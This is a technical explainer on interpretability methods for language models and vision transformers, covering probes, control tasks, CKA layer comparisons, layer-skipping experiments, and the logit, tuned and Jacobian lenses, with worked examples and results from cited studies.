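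2. **Flag outliers.** Hong and colleagues use a threshold based on the median and the interquartile range, which a few huge values can't distort, and keep patches that stand out over several neighbouring layers. Plot the distribution before trusting any threshold. Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, compared two published criteria on the image tokens inside 25 language models that accept images. One compares a token's largest entries with the typical size of its own entries, and it flagged at least 83% of image tokens in 21 of the models. The other compares them with the median over the whole layer, requiring a ratio of at least 1,000. It flagged at most 1% and split the models cleanly: fifteen never exceeded 877, and the other ten all reached at least 5,278. One image isn't enough either. In nine of those ten models, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range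 could create or remove an outlier, usually without changing the model's answer. Nobody should assume that outliers in a plain ViT are sturdier.

3. **Find the sinks and inspect their value vectors.** Do this separately from the norms, since either can occur without the other. Fesser and colleagues count a sink when at least 90% of the tokens in a head give half or more of their attention to the same token. They call it NOP-like if its value is at most 0.2 times the average length of the other values, and broadcast-like from 0.5 upwards. Leave anything in between unclassified. For broadcast candidates, check the stable rank too.

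4. **Only then interpret the map.** Plot $A_{ij}\lVert v_j\rVert$, the attention weight times the length of the value, beside the raw weights. A patch that is bright in the raw map and dark in the other is a parking place. Rollout can't make this distinction. In the three-token example, if patch 2 had a value of zero in the first block, it would have passed nothing to any token, and rollout would still give it 0.28. Chefer and colleagues' version is safer here, because the gradient with respect to an attention weight is the dot product of $v_j$ with the gradient at the head's output, and so vanishes when $v_j$ does. If the model has registers, report how much attention they take before rescaling the rest to fill the picture.

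5. **Compare patch averages with and without the flagged tokens.** Suppose 4 of 196 patches have ten times the normal length. They make up 2% of the tokens and 17% of the total length. Their share of the average can be much larger, because outliers that point in similar directions add up while ordinary patches partly cancel. Dropping them may also discard real information about the image, so if the two averages lead to different conclusions, give both.

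## Testing what each layer encodes

An attention map shows which tokens a head attends to, but not what information those tokens encode. To study that, researchers train probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a word or patch from its hidden state. A probe needs labelled examples but no vocabulary or class layer, so the same code works for BERT, a supervised ViT and DINO. It is often easy to get a high score but harder to tell what it shows about the model. Language researchers had found several of the problems with interpreting probe scores before the first ViT appeared.

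### Training a probe

The basic procedure is the same for text and images.

1. Choose a property for which labels exist, such as a word's part of speech, the object a patch lies on, or the patch's row in the image.
2. Freeze the model, run it on the labelled examples and save the hidden states after every block. If the weights could change, the model would adapt to the new task, and the probe would no longer measure what the original training had put there.
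3. For each layer $\ell$, fit a separate linear classifier, $\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(W_\ell h^\ell + b_\ell)$, on the saved states.
4. Measure accuracy on examples the probe hasn't seen, and plot it against depth.
5. Run the same probe on controls: the embeddings before the first block, the states of an untrained copy of the network, and a task with random labels. Report the accuracy of always guessing the commonest label too.

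For a ViT, the analyst also has to choose whether to probe [CLS], single patch tokens or the average of the patch tokens, and should keep outlier patches and registers out of the patch data. Patch labels usually come from hand-drawn object masks, with each patch taking the label that covers most of its pixels. All patches from one image should go into the same set, either training or test, because neighbouring patches are so alike that a probe tested on a patch next to one it trained on can score well by memorising the training patches.

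### The order of tasks in BERT

The best-known result from probing concerns the order in which BERT's layers encode grammar and meaning. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed frozen BERT models on eight labelling tasks. The probe received only the vectors of the one or two spans of text it had to label, so any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

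They didn't simply compare one layer with the next, because information about a span may be spread over several layers. Instead they trained a series of probes, where probe $\ell$ could use a learned weighted average of layers 0 to $\ell$. The gain from adding layer $\ell$ is $\Delta^{\ell} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{\ell}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{\ell-1})$, and the "expected layer" averages the layer numbers, weighted by these gains:

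$$\bar E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{\ell}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{\ell}}.$$

Suppose a three-layer model scores 60 from the embeddings alone, then 80, 90 and 90 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added in turn. The gains are 20, 10 and 0, so the expected layer is $(1\cdot 20 + 2\cdot 10)/30 \approx 1.3$.

BERT-large encoded parts of speech earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network. This order holds only on average. For example, in a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a place, and changed the label to an organisation only after the semantic role had become clear.

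The results also depend on the measure. Most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7 of 24, but when a probe could use all the layers, it put most of its weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow cues. In BERT-base, for instance, a probe got 89% of part-of-speech tags right from the embeddings.

In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the findings but rejected the conclusion that BERT works through a pipeline. They sorted the test examples by context length, the number of words an example spans. At every length, the expected layer for dependencies was lower than for named entities. But when the dependency examples were all long and the entity examples all short, the order reversed. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 different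 rankings of seven tasks. Ranking properties by layer therefore requires examples of matched difficulty. In images, the obvious things to match are object size and the distance between patches.

### The structural probe

A sentence's grammar is a tree, which no classifier of single words can test as a whole. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether the geometry of the hidden states matches that tree. Their probe is one matrix $B$, which defines a squared distance between two words:

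$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big).$$

They trained $B$ to make this number match the count of links between the two words in the parse tree, by minimising

$$\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_{\text{tree}}(w_i,w_j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\Big|$$

over sentences $s$ of $|s|$ words. They used the squared distance because it worked better in practice, and a small case suggests why. In "the dog barked", "dog" has a link to each of the other two words, which are therefore two links apart. Put "dog" at $(0,0)$, "the" at $(1,0)$ and "barked" at $(0,1)$. The squared distances are exactly 1, 1 and 2, whereas the plain distance between "the" and "barked" is 1.41. Any tree fits squared distances in this way if each link gets a direction of its own.

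Hewitt and Manning turned the predicted distances back into a tree by joining all the words with the set of links that had the smallest total distance. They then calculated the share of links that were correct. ELMo, in the table below, is an older, recurrent language model.

| Hidden states | Correct links |
|---|---|
| None (join each word to the next) | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
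| The same, plus an untrained context layer | 59.8% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained network has learned nothing about English but still beats the simple rule by 11 points, so training explains only BERT's lead over the untrained network. Representing the tree also takes few dimensions, as accuracy stopped rising once $B$ mapped to 64 or 128 dimensions, out of BERT-base's 768.

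### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe has its own weights and its own training data. If the hidden states identify each word, a large enough probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun, whether or not the model represents nouns at all. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept the same wherever the word appears, and trained the probe to predict these tags as well. No language model has learned a random tag, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. They then defined

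$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe on states from ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of $97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0$. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The bigger probe gains a tenth of a point on the real tags and over 21 points on memorising the random ones, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on the real tags only to 97.2% and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help.

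Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Probes predict parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but the second layer has higher selectivity, at 31.4. The first layer stays closer to the identity of the word, so its small lead may arise because a probe can memorise words more easily from it.

This control must be adapted for a ViT, because patches have no types that recur from image to image. The closest substitute is to cluster patches by their pixels and give each cluster a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising appearance. If the property being probed could depend on location, as "sky" does, it is also worth running a control that gives each grid position a random label. An untrained copy of the ViT can be used as a control without adaptation.

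### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Tenney and colleagues stated this limit themselves. The natural test is to remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes, an approach that Elazar and colleagues named amnesic probing in 2021. For a linear probe with a single weight vector $w$, removal means subtracting the part of the state that lies along it:

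$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The analyst then trains a new probe on the edited states $h'$, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. Running the rest of the model on the final edited states shows whether the output depended on the removed directions. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage any edit of that size would do.

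Recent results suggest that a model can leave much of the information a probe detects unused. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed sparse features, a finer unit than a probe direction, from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. When they removed features that contributed to a toxicity probe but not to the next word, the probe's average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the predicted word never changed. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word changed it every time and moved the probe's score by less than one point. The first result partly follows from the method, because they had excluded every feature that mattered to the word. When they removed the features that contributed to both, the word changed in 38% of prompts, so the model does use some of what the probe reads.

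*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many of the wrong answers that image-accepting language models give about an object's colour, material or shape occur even though the right answer can be decoded from the image tokens. The estimates are 84.4% for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Because a probe can give both false positives and false negatives, the paper also derives lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0% from how the probe behaves when the object is easier or harder to see. These bounds rest on an assumption about the probe that nobody can check directly. There is some independent support, though, because raising the model's attention to the object corrected twice the share of errors when the probe had found the evidence as when it hadn't.

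### Class and position in a ViT's layers

Raghu and colleagues probed ViT-B/32 for image class, using ten labelled ImageNet images per class. They fitted a separate probe to each token at each layer and averaged the accuracies. Patch tokens did poorly even in the last layers when the ViT was trained to classify from [CLS], but they did well when it was trained to classify from the average of all patches. In the latter model, a single token near the top was about as accurate as all the tokens pooled.

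The readout used in training thus determines where class information ends up, since a [CLS] model's final patch states don't affect its prediction. The patch tokens may still be informative despite the low score, because the probe had to predict the label of the whole image from one patch. A token that accurately represents sky would fail this test when the label is "goldfinch".

Probe accuracy also depends on pre-training. Class probes were about 30 percentage points more accurate on large ViTs trained on 300 million images than on ones trained only on ImageNet, and they were already more accurate in the middle layers. A curve of accuracy against depth therefore describes one trained model and shouldn't be generalised to all ViTs.

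On position, Raghu and colleagues found that final patch tokens still resemble their own part of the image, although tokens at the edge also resemble other edge patches. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, found that a token's position becomes harder to decode in the deeper layers of DINOv2. These results need not conflict, because the studies used different models and measured different things. A token can still resemble its own patch while losing information about its grid coordinates.

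### Which patches belong together

Li and colleagues' main subject was object binding, the grouping of parts into one object. Their probe takes two patch tokens and predicts whether they lie on the same object, so it is the closest relative in vision of the structural probe. Its score before the final sigmoid is

$$s(x,y) = x^{\top}W^{\top}S\,W y + b = \sum_{r=1}^{k}s_r\,(w_r\cdot x)(w_r\cdot y) + b, \qquad s_r = \pm 1,$$

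where $W$ maps each token to $k$ dimensions, far fewer than the original width, and $S$ is a diagonal matrix of signs. Expanding the structural probe's distance gives

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert Bh_i\rVert^2 + \lVert Bh_j\rVert^2 - 2\,(Bh_i)\cdot(Bh_j).$$

Both probes project two tokens into a small space and compare them by multiplying their entries. The structural probe is stricter because its output has to behave as a squared length, so it is never negative and is zero between a word and itself. It also has to reproduce a graded number for every pair of words. The binding probe only has to give a yes or no answer, and its minus signs let agreement in some dimensions count against a match.

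Li and colleagues trained it on scenes from ADE20K, at 1,369 patches per image. Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of pairs.

| Model | Best accuracy | Depth of best layer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 0.13 |

MAE, which He and colleagues trained to fill in hidden patches, has the same basic architecture as the others but barely beats the baseline. This is good evidence that binding comes from the training objective and that the probe can't produce signs of binding from just any ViT.

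They also tried a linear probe, $\sigma(w\cdot x + w\cdot y + b)$, and took its lower accuracy as a sign that ViTs encode binding in quadratic form. That inference is weak, because an additive probe can't represent whether two patches belong to the same object, whatever the representation. If patch $a$ comes from one object and patch $b$ from another, the pair $(a, b)$ scores exactly halfway between $(a, a)$ and $(b, b)$ before the sigmoid, so it can never score below both. The comparison with pointwise probes, which assign each patch to an object or a class and then check whether the assignments match, is more informative. Those probes did worse than comparing the tokens directly.

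To see how binding develops, Li and colleagues used an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. Early layers grouped patches by surface appearance, middle layers by individual car, and late layers put all the red cars together.

They then tested whether DINOv2 uses the signal. At layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they took the part of each patch's token that the probe reads and shuffled it among the image's patches. In instance segmentation, which outlines each object separately, overlap with the true outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Giving all patches of an object the same average binding vector raised the overlap to 37.0%. These experiments test more than whether the signal can be decoded, but shuffling a subspace also scrambles whatever else it holds. Shuffling a random subspace of equal size would show how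 much of the damage is specific to binding. Li and colleagues don't claim to have established a causal link with performance.

What the probe detects may also be less than an object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, applied the kind of control that Slobodkin and colleagues had called for, holding object size fixed while varying the distance $d$ between two patches of the same object. The predicted probability of "same" fell with distance, roughly as

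$$P(\text{same}\mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

In DINOv3-Large, the same-object signal for the largest objects dropped from 0.74 for patches up to 3 apart to 0.50 for patches 22 to 32 apart. The decline appeared with three types of probe, two datasets and both CLIP and DINO models, although its size varied with the probe, from 0.19 to 0.44 in DINOv3. If patch A belongs to the same object as patch B, and B to the same object as C, then A and C should also belong to the same object. A signal that fades with distance breaks this rule, because each patch on a bus matches its neighbour but the patches at the two ends don't match each other.

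Singal attributes the floor $c$ to object class. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. This gap was at least twice as large as the one for plain similarity between tokens. On the COCO dataset the floor was 0.43, below the 0.5 base rate in the probe's balanced training data, so it is evidence of binding only if patches of different objects score even lower at the same distance.

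### Comparing layers without labels

Probes can test only for properties that someone has labelled. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers without labels. It measures how closely the layers agree on which inputs resemble each other, rather than matching neurons one by one.

Run $m$ images through the model and stack the activations of one layer into a matrix $X$ with $m$ rows, and those of the other into $Y$. The matrix $K = XX^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every pair of images in the first layer, and $L = YY^{\top}$ does the same for the second. Centre both with $H = I - \frac1m \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, giving $K' = HKH$ and $L' = HLH$. Then

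$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{vec}(K')\cdot\mathrm{vec}(L')}{(m-1)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

Here vec flattens a matrix into a vector. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and if each layer had a single neuron, it would equal the squared correlation between the two neurons. Rotating a layer's activations, reordering its neurons or multiplying all its activations by a constant leaves CKA unchanged, and the two layers can have different widths, so CKA can be used to compare a ViT with a convolutional network.

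Raghu and colleagues compared layers' representations using 10,240 images at a time. The layers of a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, fell into distinct stages. A ViT's layers were much more uniform, and even its low and high layers were highly similar. The lower half of the ResNet resembled about the lowest quarter of the ViT, so the ViT reached similar representations in fewer layers. The top third of the ViT did not closely resemble any layers of the ResNet, probably because these ViT layers mainly work on the [CLS] token.

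Much of this uniformity follows from the residual stream, because each block adds an update to its input, and the output resembles the input when that update is relatively small. If the update is a fifth as long as the token's vector and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity of input and output is $1/\sqrt{1.04} \approx 0.98$, whatever the block computed. Raghu and colleagues confirmed the role of these skip connections by training ViTs without them in one chosen block. The layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it, yet accuracy fell by only 4% when it was a middle block.

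High CKA similarity between two layers doesn't prove that the later one does nothing useful, since a small update can determine the predicted class. The layers may also hold different information, because CKA gives most weight to the directions with the largest variation, and a property that a probe could read may lie in a direction with little variation. High similarity is even weaker evidence that the layers compute the same function, and proving that requires an experiment on the layers themselves.

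### Skipping, swapping and repeating layers

The simplest such experiment deletes a layer and passes its input straight to the next one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer of the language model it tested was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely raised the prediction error. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) found that language models keep 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy after losing a layer or having two adjacent layers swapped, and that deeper models are more robust.

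Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, found that the middle layers had highly similar hidden states in both Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. Performance declined gradually when they skipped several of these layers, and less steeply when they ran the same layers in random or reverse order. It fell most on mathematical word problems. But when they replaced the middle layers with copies of the central one, performance soon fell to the level of guessing, much worse than when they left those layers out. The middle layers therefore seem to share a representation format but perform different functions.

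Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, moved a hidden state from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. When they did this in an early layer of Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. When they did it from a later layer onward, the model answered "positive" or "negative".

*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the link between layer similarity and function in ViTs. The researchers computed the cosine similarity of each token with itself at every other layer and found that the layers of many ViTs fall into a few contiguous phases. Similarity predicted which layers were interchangeable in DINOv2-Base, where replacing a layer with another from the same phase preserved accuracy, but replacing it with one from a different phase destroyed it.

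Their larger claim is that a few blocks, each applied several times in a row, can replace the whole stack of layers. To test it, they built a substitute model called Raptor. An algorithm first divides the layers into $k$ phases, maximising similarity within phases and minimising it between them. One new block per phase is then trained to reproduce the hidden states of every layer in that phase, first with the correct input at each step and later with its own previous output. The second stage is essential, because a Raptor trained only on correct inputs reached 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet.

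| Model | Distinct blocks | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor | 2 | 81.2% | 39.6% |
| Raptor | 3 | 83.0% | 43.0% |
| Raptor | 4 | 83.2% | 43.6% |
| DINOv2-Base | 12 | 84.5% | 47.5% |
| DINOv2-Small | 12 | 80.9% | 44.6% |

All these scores come from linear probes on frozen models. With three blocks, Raptor keeps 98% of the original model's accuracy in classifying images but only 91% of its score in labelling every patch, a task on which even DINOv2-Small does better. Researchers who use such a substitute to study patch tokens are therefore working with a noticeably poorer copy of the original.

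The result doesn't contradict what Sun and colleagues found in language models. They reused an existing layer without any further training, whereas Raptor's blocks are new and trained to imitate a whole phase. Each block also receives a learned vector for the number of the layer it is imitating, which lets it behave differently at each step. A block's ability to imitate four layers therefore doesn't show that those layers were the same. Raptor reconstructed the hidden states of untrained ViTs even better than those of trained ones, so part of the repetitive structure must come from the architecture. Training also plays a role, since ViTs whose training randomly skipped layers had more similar layers and were easier to imitate.

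Other researchers have built the repetition in from the start. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) describes a ViT that reuses one block throughout and adjusts its weights according to depth. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) omits that adjustment, so any difference between steps must come from the hidden state. These models make it much easier to follow one attention head or MLP neuron across depth, because the same one is used at every step, but they don't show how an ordinary ViT uses its twelve blocks.

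## Reading hidden states through the output layer

A probe has its own weights, and its score may reflect what those weights learned. The logit lens avoids this by using the model's own output matrix as the decoder. The analyst multiplies a hidden state from an earlier layer by this matrix to get a ranking of words for a language model, or of classes for a supervised ViT. This requires no training and only one forward pass.

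### The logit lens on text

The pseudonymous author nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It relies on the residual stream being a sum. Let $x^{\ell}$ be a token's hidden state after block $\ell$, and let $F_k$ be everything that block $k$ adds to it. The model's final logits are

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(x^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big),$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix and LN the final LayerNorm. The logit lens leaves out the sum:

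$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x^{\ell}) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x^{\ell}).$$

This is what the model would output if someone deleted every block after $\ell$.

In the 48-block version of GPT-2, the earliest layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right type, and later layers gave better predictions. After "GPT-3, an aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor" and ended with "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million" and later a comma, although the text continued with "billion". By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually among the top candidates.

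A network could rotate all its vectors in every layer and still compute the same outputs, but the logit lens would then show nothing sensible. GPT-2 doesn't do this, and nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why. The first is that residual connections keep successive layers in the same coordinates unless training pushes them to change. The second is that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours many small steps over one large one. ViTs have the same residual connections, which was a good reason to expect the lens to work on them too.

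### The final LayerNorm

The lens has to include the final LayerNorm, because the output matrix has only ever received normalised vectors. Written out,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + c,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of the entries of $x$, and $g$ and $c$ are learned vectors. Dividing by $\sigma$ puts short and long states on the same scale. Suppose a state gives two classes logits of 2 and 0, which a softmax turns into 88% and 12%. Without the division, a state a quarter as long in the same direction would give 0.5 and 0, or 62% and 38%, and the early layer would look less certain only because its vector is shorter. The learned factors in $g$ matter as well, because they weight some entries more than others and can change which class comes first.

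Researchers have handled normalisation in different ways. nostalgebraist normalised the states but left out the learned part. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, applies the matching normalisation to any state that hasn't already been normalised, and takes two readings per block, one before attention and one before the MLP. Vilas and colleagues' formula for ViTs omits LayerNorm, but so do their equations for the blocks, so the omission may only be shorthand. Reproducing their numbers would require checking the code.

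A simple test of a new implementation is whether the lens, applied to the [CLS] state after the last block, exactly reproduces the model's own logits, including any bias term in the class layer. Outlier patches need separate treatment because when a few huge entries dominate a patch's state, the lens mostly decodes those entries.

### Why early layers decode badly

The logit lens works much worse on some other language models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked word in more than half the layers was often the input word rather than a plausible continuation.

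Part of the problem is that the lens replaces all later updates with zero, although their average may be far from zero. If a ViT's later blocks lowered the "goldfinch" logit by 3 on every image, the lens would overestimate that logit by 3 in the earlier layers.

The coordinates also change with depth. Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two dimensions with such high variance that they dominate the statistics of the hidden states. Even without these dimensions, the covariance of the hidden states drifted steadily from layer to layer, and in many models it changed sharply at the end. An early layer may therefore represent a property clearly, but in a direction that the output matrix assigns to something else.

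"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" measured the logit lens's bias by averaging its word probabilities over a large body of text and comparing them with the average of the model's final probabilities. The two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits. An analyst can run the same check on a ViT by averaging class probabilities over a few thousand images. If one class leads in an early layer on nearly every image, its lead is not evidence of what any particular image shows.

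### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected these errors with a small learned map for each layer, which they called a translator:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(x^{\ell}) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\ell}).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ makes up for the missing average update, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. The model and its output matrix stay frozen. Training starts from the identity map and minimises the divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's final one,

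$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\ell}^{\text{lens}}\big)\Big].$$

The translator is trained to match the model's own output, not the correct answer, so learning facts that the model gets wrong would not lower its training loss.

The tuned lens had lower prediction error than the logit lens on all the model families in the study, and much less bias. Belrose and colleagues also searched for the directions that most influenced the tuned lens and removed them from the model's hidden states. Removing them tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, which is better evidence than most probing studies offer. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B worked as well, or nearly as well, on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

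A tuned lens has less of an advantage in a ViT. In the GPT-2 model above, with vectors of width 1,600 and 50,257 vocabulary entries, a translator matrix has 2.6 million weights, while a new output matrix for one layer would have 80 million. In ViT-B/16, the figures are 590,000 and 768,000, so a tuned lens is not much smaller than an ordinary probe for the 1,000 classes, though it still keeps the model's own class directions.

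A tuned lens is straightforward to train for [CLS], because every image comes with a final class distribution to match. Patch tokens have no such target. A patch translator trained to match the final [CLS] prediction learns to guess the image's label from one patch, as a probe does. One trained to match the patch's own projection after the last block learns to imitate an output the ViT was never trained to produce. Joseph listed a tuned lens for ViT patches as an open problem in 2024, and building one will require choosing a target first.

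### Does the tuned lens skip steps?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, argues that a map trained to predict the final output, such as the tuned lens, can hide the steps by which the model gets there. Citing experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, it reports that the tuned lens skips more of the intermediate computation than the logit lens does.

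The training loss makes a tuned lens likely to show an answer before the model has worked it out. Suppose a ViT's fourth block has detected black and white stripes but hasn't yet combined them with anything else. In the training images, stripes usually lead to a final prediction of "zebra", so the lens's translator can lower its loss by mapping the stripe direction onto the zebra row of the class matrix. The tuned lens then shows "zebra" at block 4 because the final answer is predictable from that layer, even though the model hasn't yet reached it. An early answer from a tuned lens is therefore weak evidence of when a ViT recognises an object.

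Gurnee and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It also inserts a matrix before the final LayerNorm, but the matrix is an average of derivatives:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Each derivative measures how a small change to token $t$ at layer $\ell$ would affect the final state of that token or a later one. $J_\ell$ averages these derivatives over positions and a thousand prompts. It therefore reflects what the later layers do with a state, and it is not trained to predict the answer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth.

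The Jacobian approach may not suit small models. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* (2026) reports that even its best configuration on GPT-2 ranked tokens roughly 100 times worse than the plain logit lens. An apparent success on one measure came from predicting commas and spaces. Most ViTs are much closer in size to GPT-2 than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the logit lens is still the sensible place to start. The Jacobian approach would have one advantage in a ViT, though, because averaging the effect of a patch state on the final [CLS] state would give patch tokens a meaningful readout without a training target.

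### Projecting patches onto the class matrix

Vilas and colleagues applied the logit lens to ViTs in 2023. After every block, they multiplied the hidden state of every token, not just [CLS], by the class matrix. They used five validation images per class from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with object outlines.

To score a token, they sorted the classes by logit and looked up the position of the correct one, counting from zero. Class identifiability is

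$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{position of the correct class}}{\text{number of classes}}.$$

Suppose a patch token from a photo of a goldfinch ranks "brambling" first, "house finch" second and "goldfinch" third, out of 1,000 classes. Counting from 0, the correct class is at position 2, so $r = 1 - 2/1000 = 0.998$. A token that ranks the correct class first scores 1.

The scale is more generous than it looks. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a score of 0.95 means that 50 wrong classes came out ahead of the right one. The identifiability rate, the share of tokens that score exactly 1, is easier to interpret because random guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1%. These are the rates after the last block:

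| Model | Patch tokens with the right class first | Images with at least one such token | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
| ViT-B/16, cleaner pre-training labels | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% |
| ViT with a module that aligns tokens with classes | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% |
| ViT-B/16, averaged patches instead of [CLS] | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |

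A seventh model, fine-tuned on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, reached 90.35%, but chance there is 1%.

The rate of 60.73% is striking because training never applied the class matrix to patch tokens in the ordinary [CLS] models. The mean identifiability score also rose with depth in every model, with more variation among patches than among [CLS] tokens.

Vilas and colleagues inferred from the table's third column that even misclassified images keep information about the correct class in some patches. Chance can't explain the figure, since random guesses for 49 patches would include the correct class in only about 5% of images. But the test is lenient, because the correct class has to come first in only one of the 49 patches. If the top predictions for an image's patches span a dozen classes, the correct one will often be among them. It would help to know how often a plausible wrong class also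 comes first in at least one patch.

The last row of the table conflicts with probing results. Raghu and colleagues could decode the class from single patch tokens much better in a ViT that averaged its patches than in one that used [CLS]. With the lens, the averaging model scores lowest. The models and methods both differ, so the cause is unclear. Averaging may let each patch contribute a small part of the evidence, which a probe can detect even when the lens doesn't rank the class first for any single patch.

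### Where patches get their class information

Vilas and colleagues tested whether patches in ViT-B/32 could encode the class without information from other patches by setting attention between patches to zero. The identifiability rate fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, close to chance. Removing only the attention from patches to [CLS] left the rate unchanged. The class information in the patches therefore comes from other patches, not from [CLS].

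The size of the drop should be interpreted with some caution, because the intervention removes up to 48 sources of input in every layer, while cutting off [CLS] removes only one. Removing so many probably pushes the hidden states far outside their usual range in training, so a patch could fail partly because its vector has become abnormal, and not only because information is missing. Replacing the removed inputs with their average over many images would be a gentler test.

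They also used the object outlines to separate object patches from background patches, and then deleted one group from the input.

| ViT-B/32 patches | All patches present | Other group removed |
|---|---|---|
| On the object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Background | 56.24% | 38.68% |

The class showed up in object patches in earlier blocks than in background patches, but background patches largely caught up. Each group did worse when the other was removed. The most interesting figure, 38.68%, comes from background patches in images with no object left in them. Vilas and colleagues concluded that the class directions include typical surroundings, as when water suggests a boat. That is probably right, but a ViT could in principle also use the shape of the gap, because they removed patches after adding the position vectors and the remaining tokens still reveal where the gap is. Removing a region of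 the same shape from unrelated images would show how much the shape matters.

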